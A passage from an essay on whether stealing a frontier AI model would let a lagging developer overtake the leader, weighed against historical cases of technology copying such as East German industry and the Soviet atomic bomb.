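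Banerjee's leapfrogging requires the thief to progress faster than the leader. That could happen if the thief had more chips, or if the leader made little use of the AI in its own research. METR's findings are evidence against the second possibility, at least at Anthropic.

A theft could also draw resources away from the follower's own work. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, a Chinese developer more than six months behind steals an American model and quickly redirects its resources to adapting that model for release. This would immediately bring the developer closer to the frontier. But if those chips and engineers would otherwise have worked on its next model, the theft could crowd out its own development, as copying seems to have done in East Germany.

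Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that the value of stolen methods depends on the thief's computing power, data and engineers, though they do not forecast who would win. The historical cases support this claim. A thief with few chips and little experience would be much like the Chinese steel plants that received machines without training, unless the AI could provide the training. A thief with strong researchers and nearly as many chips as the leader would be closer to the Soviet physicists, who used what they learned from a copied bomb to design a new one.
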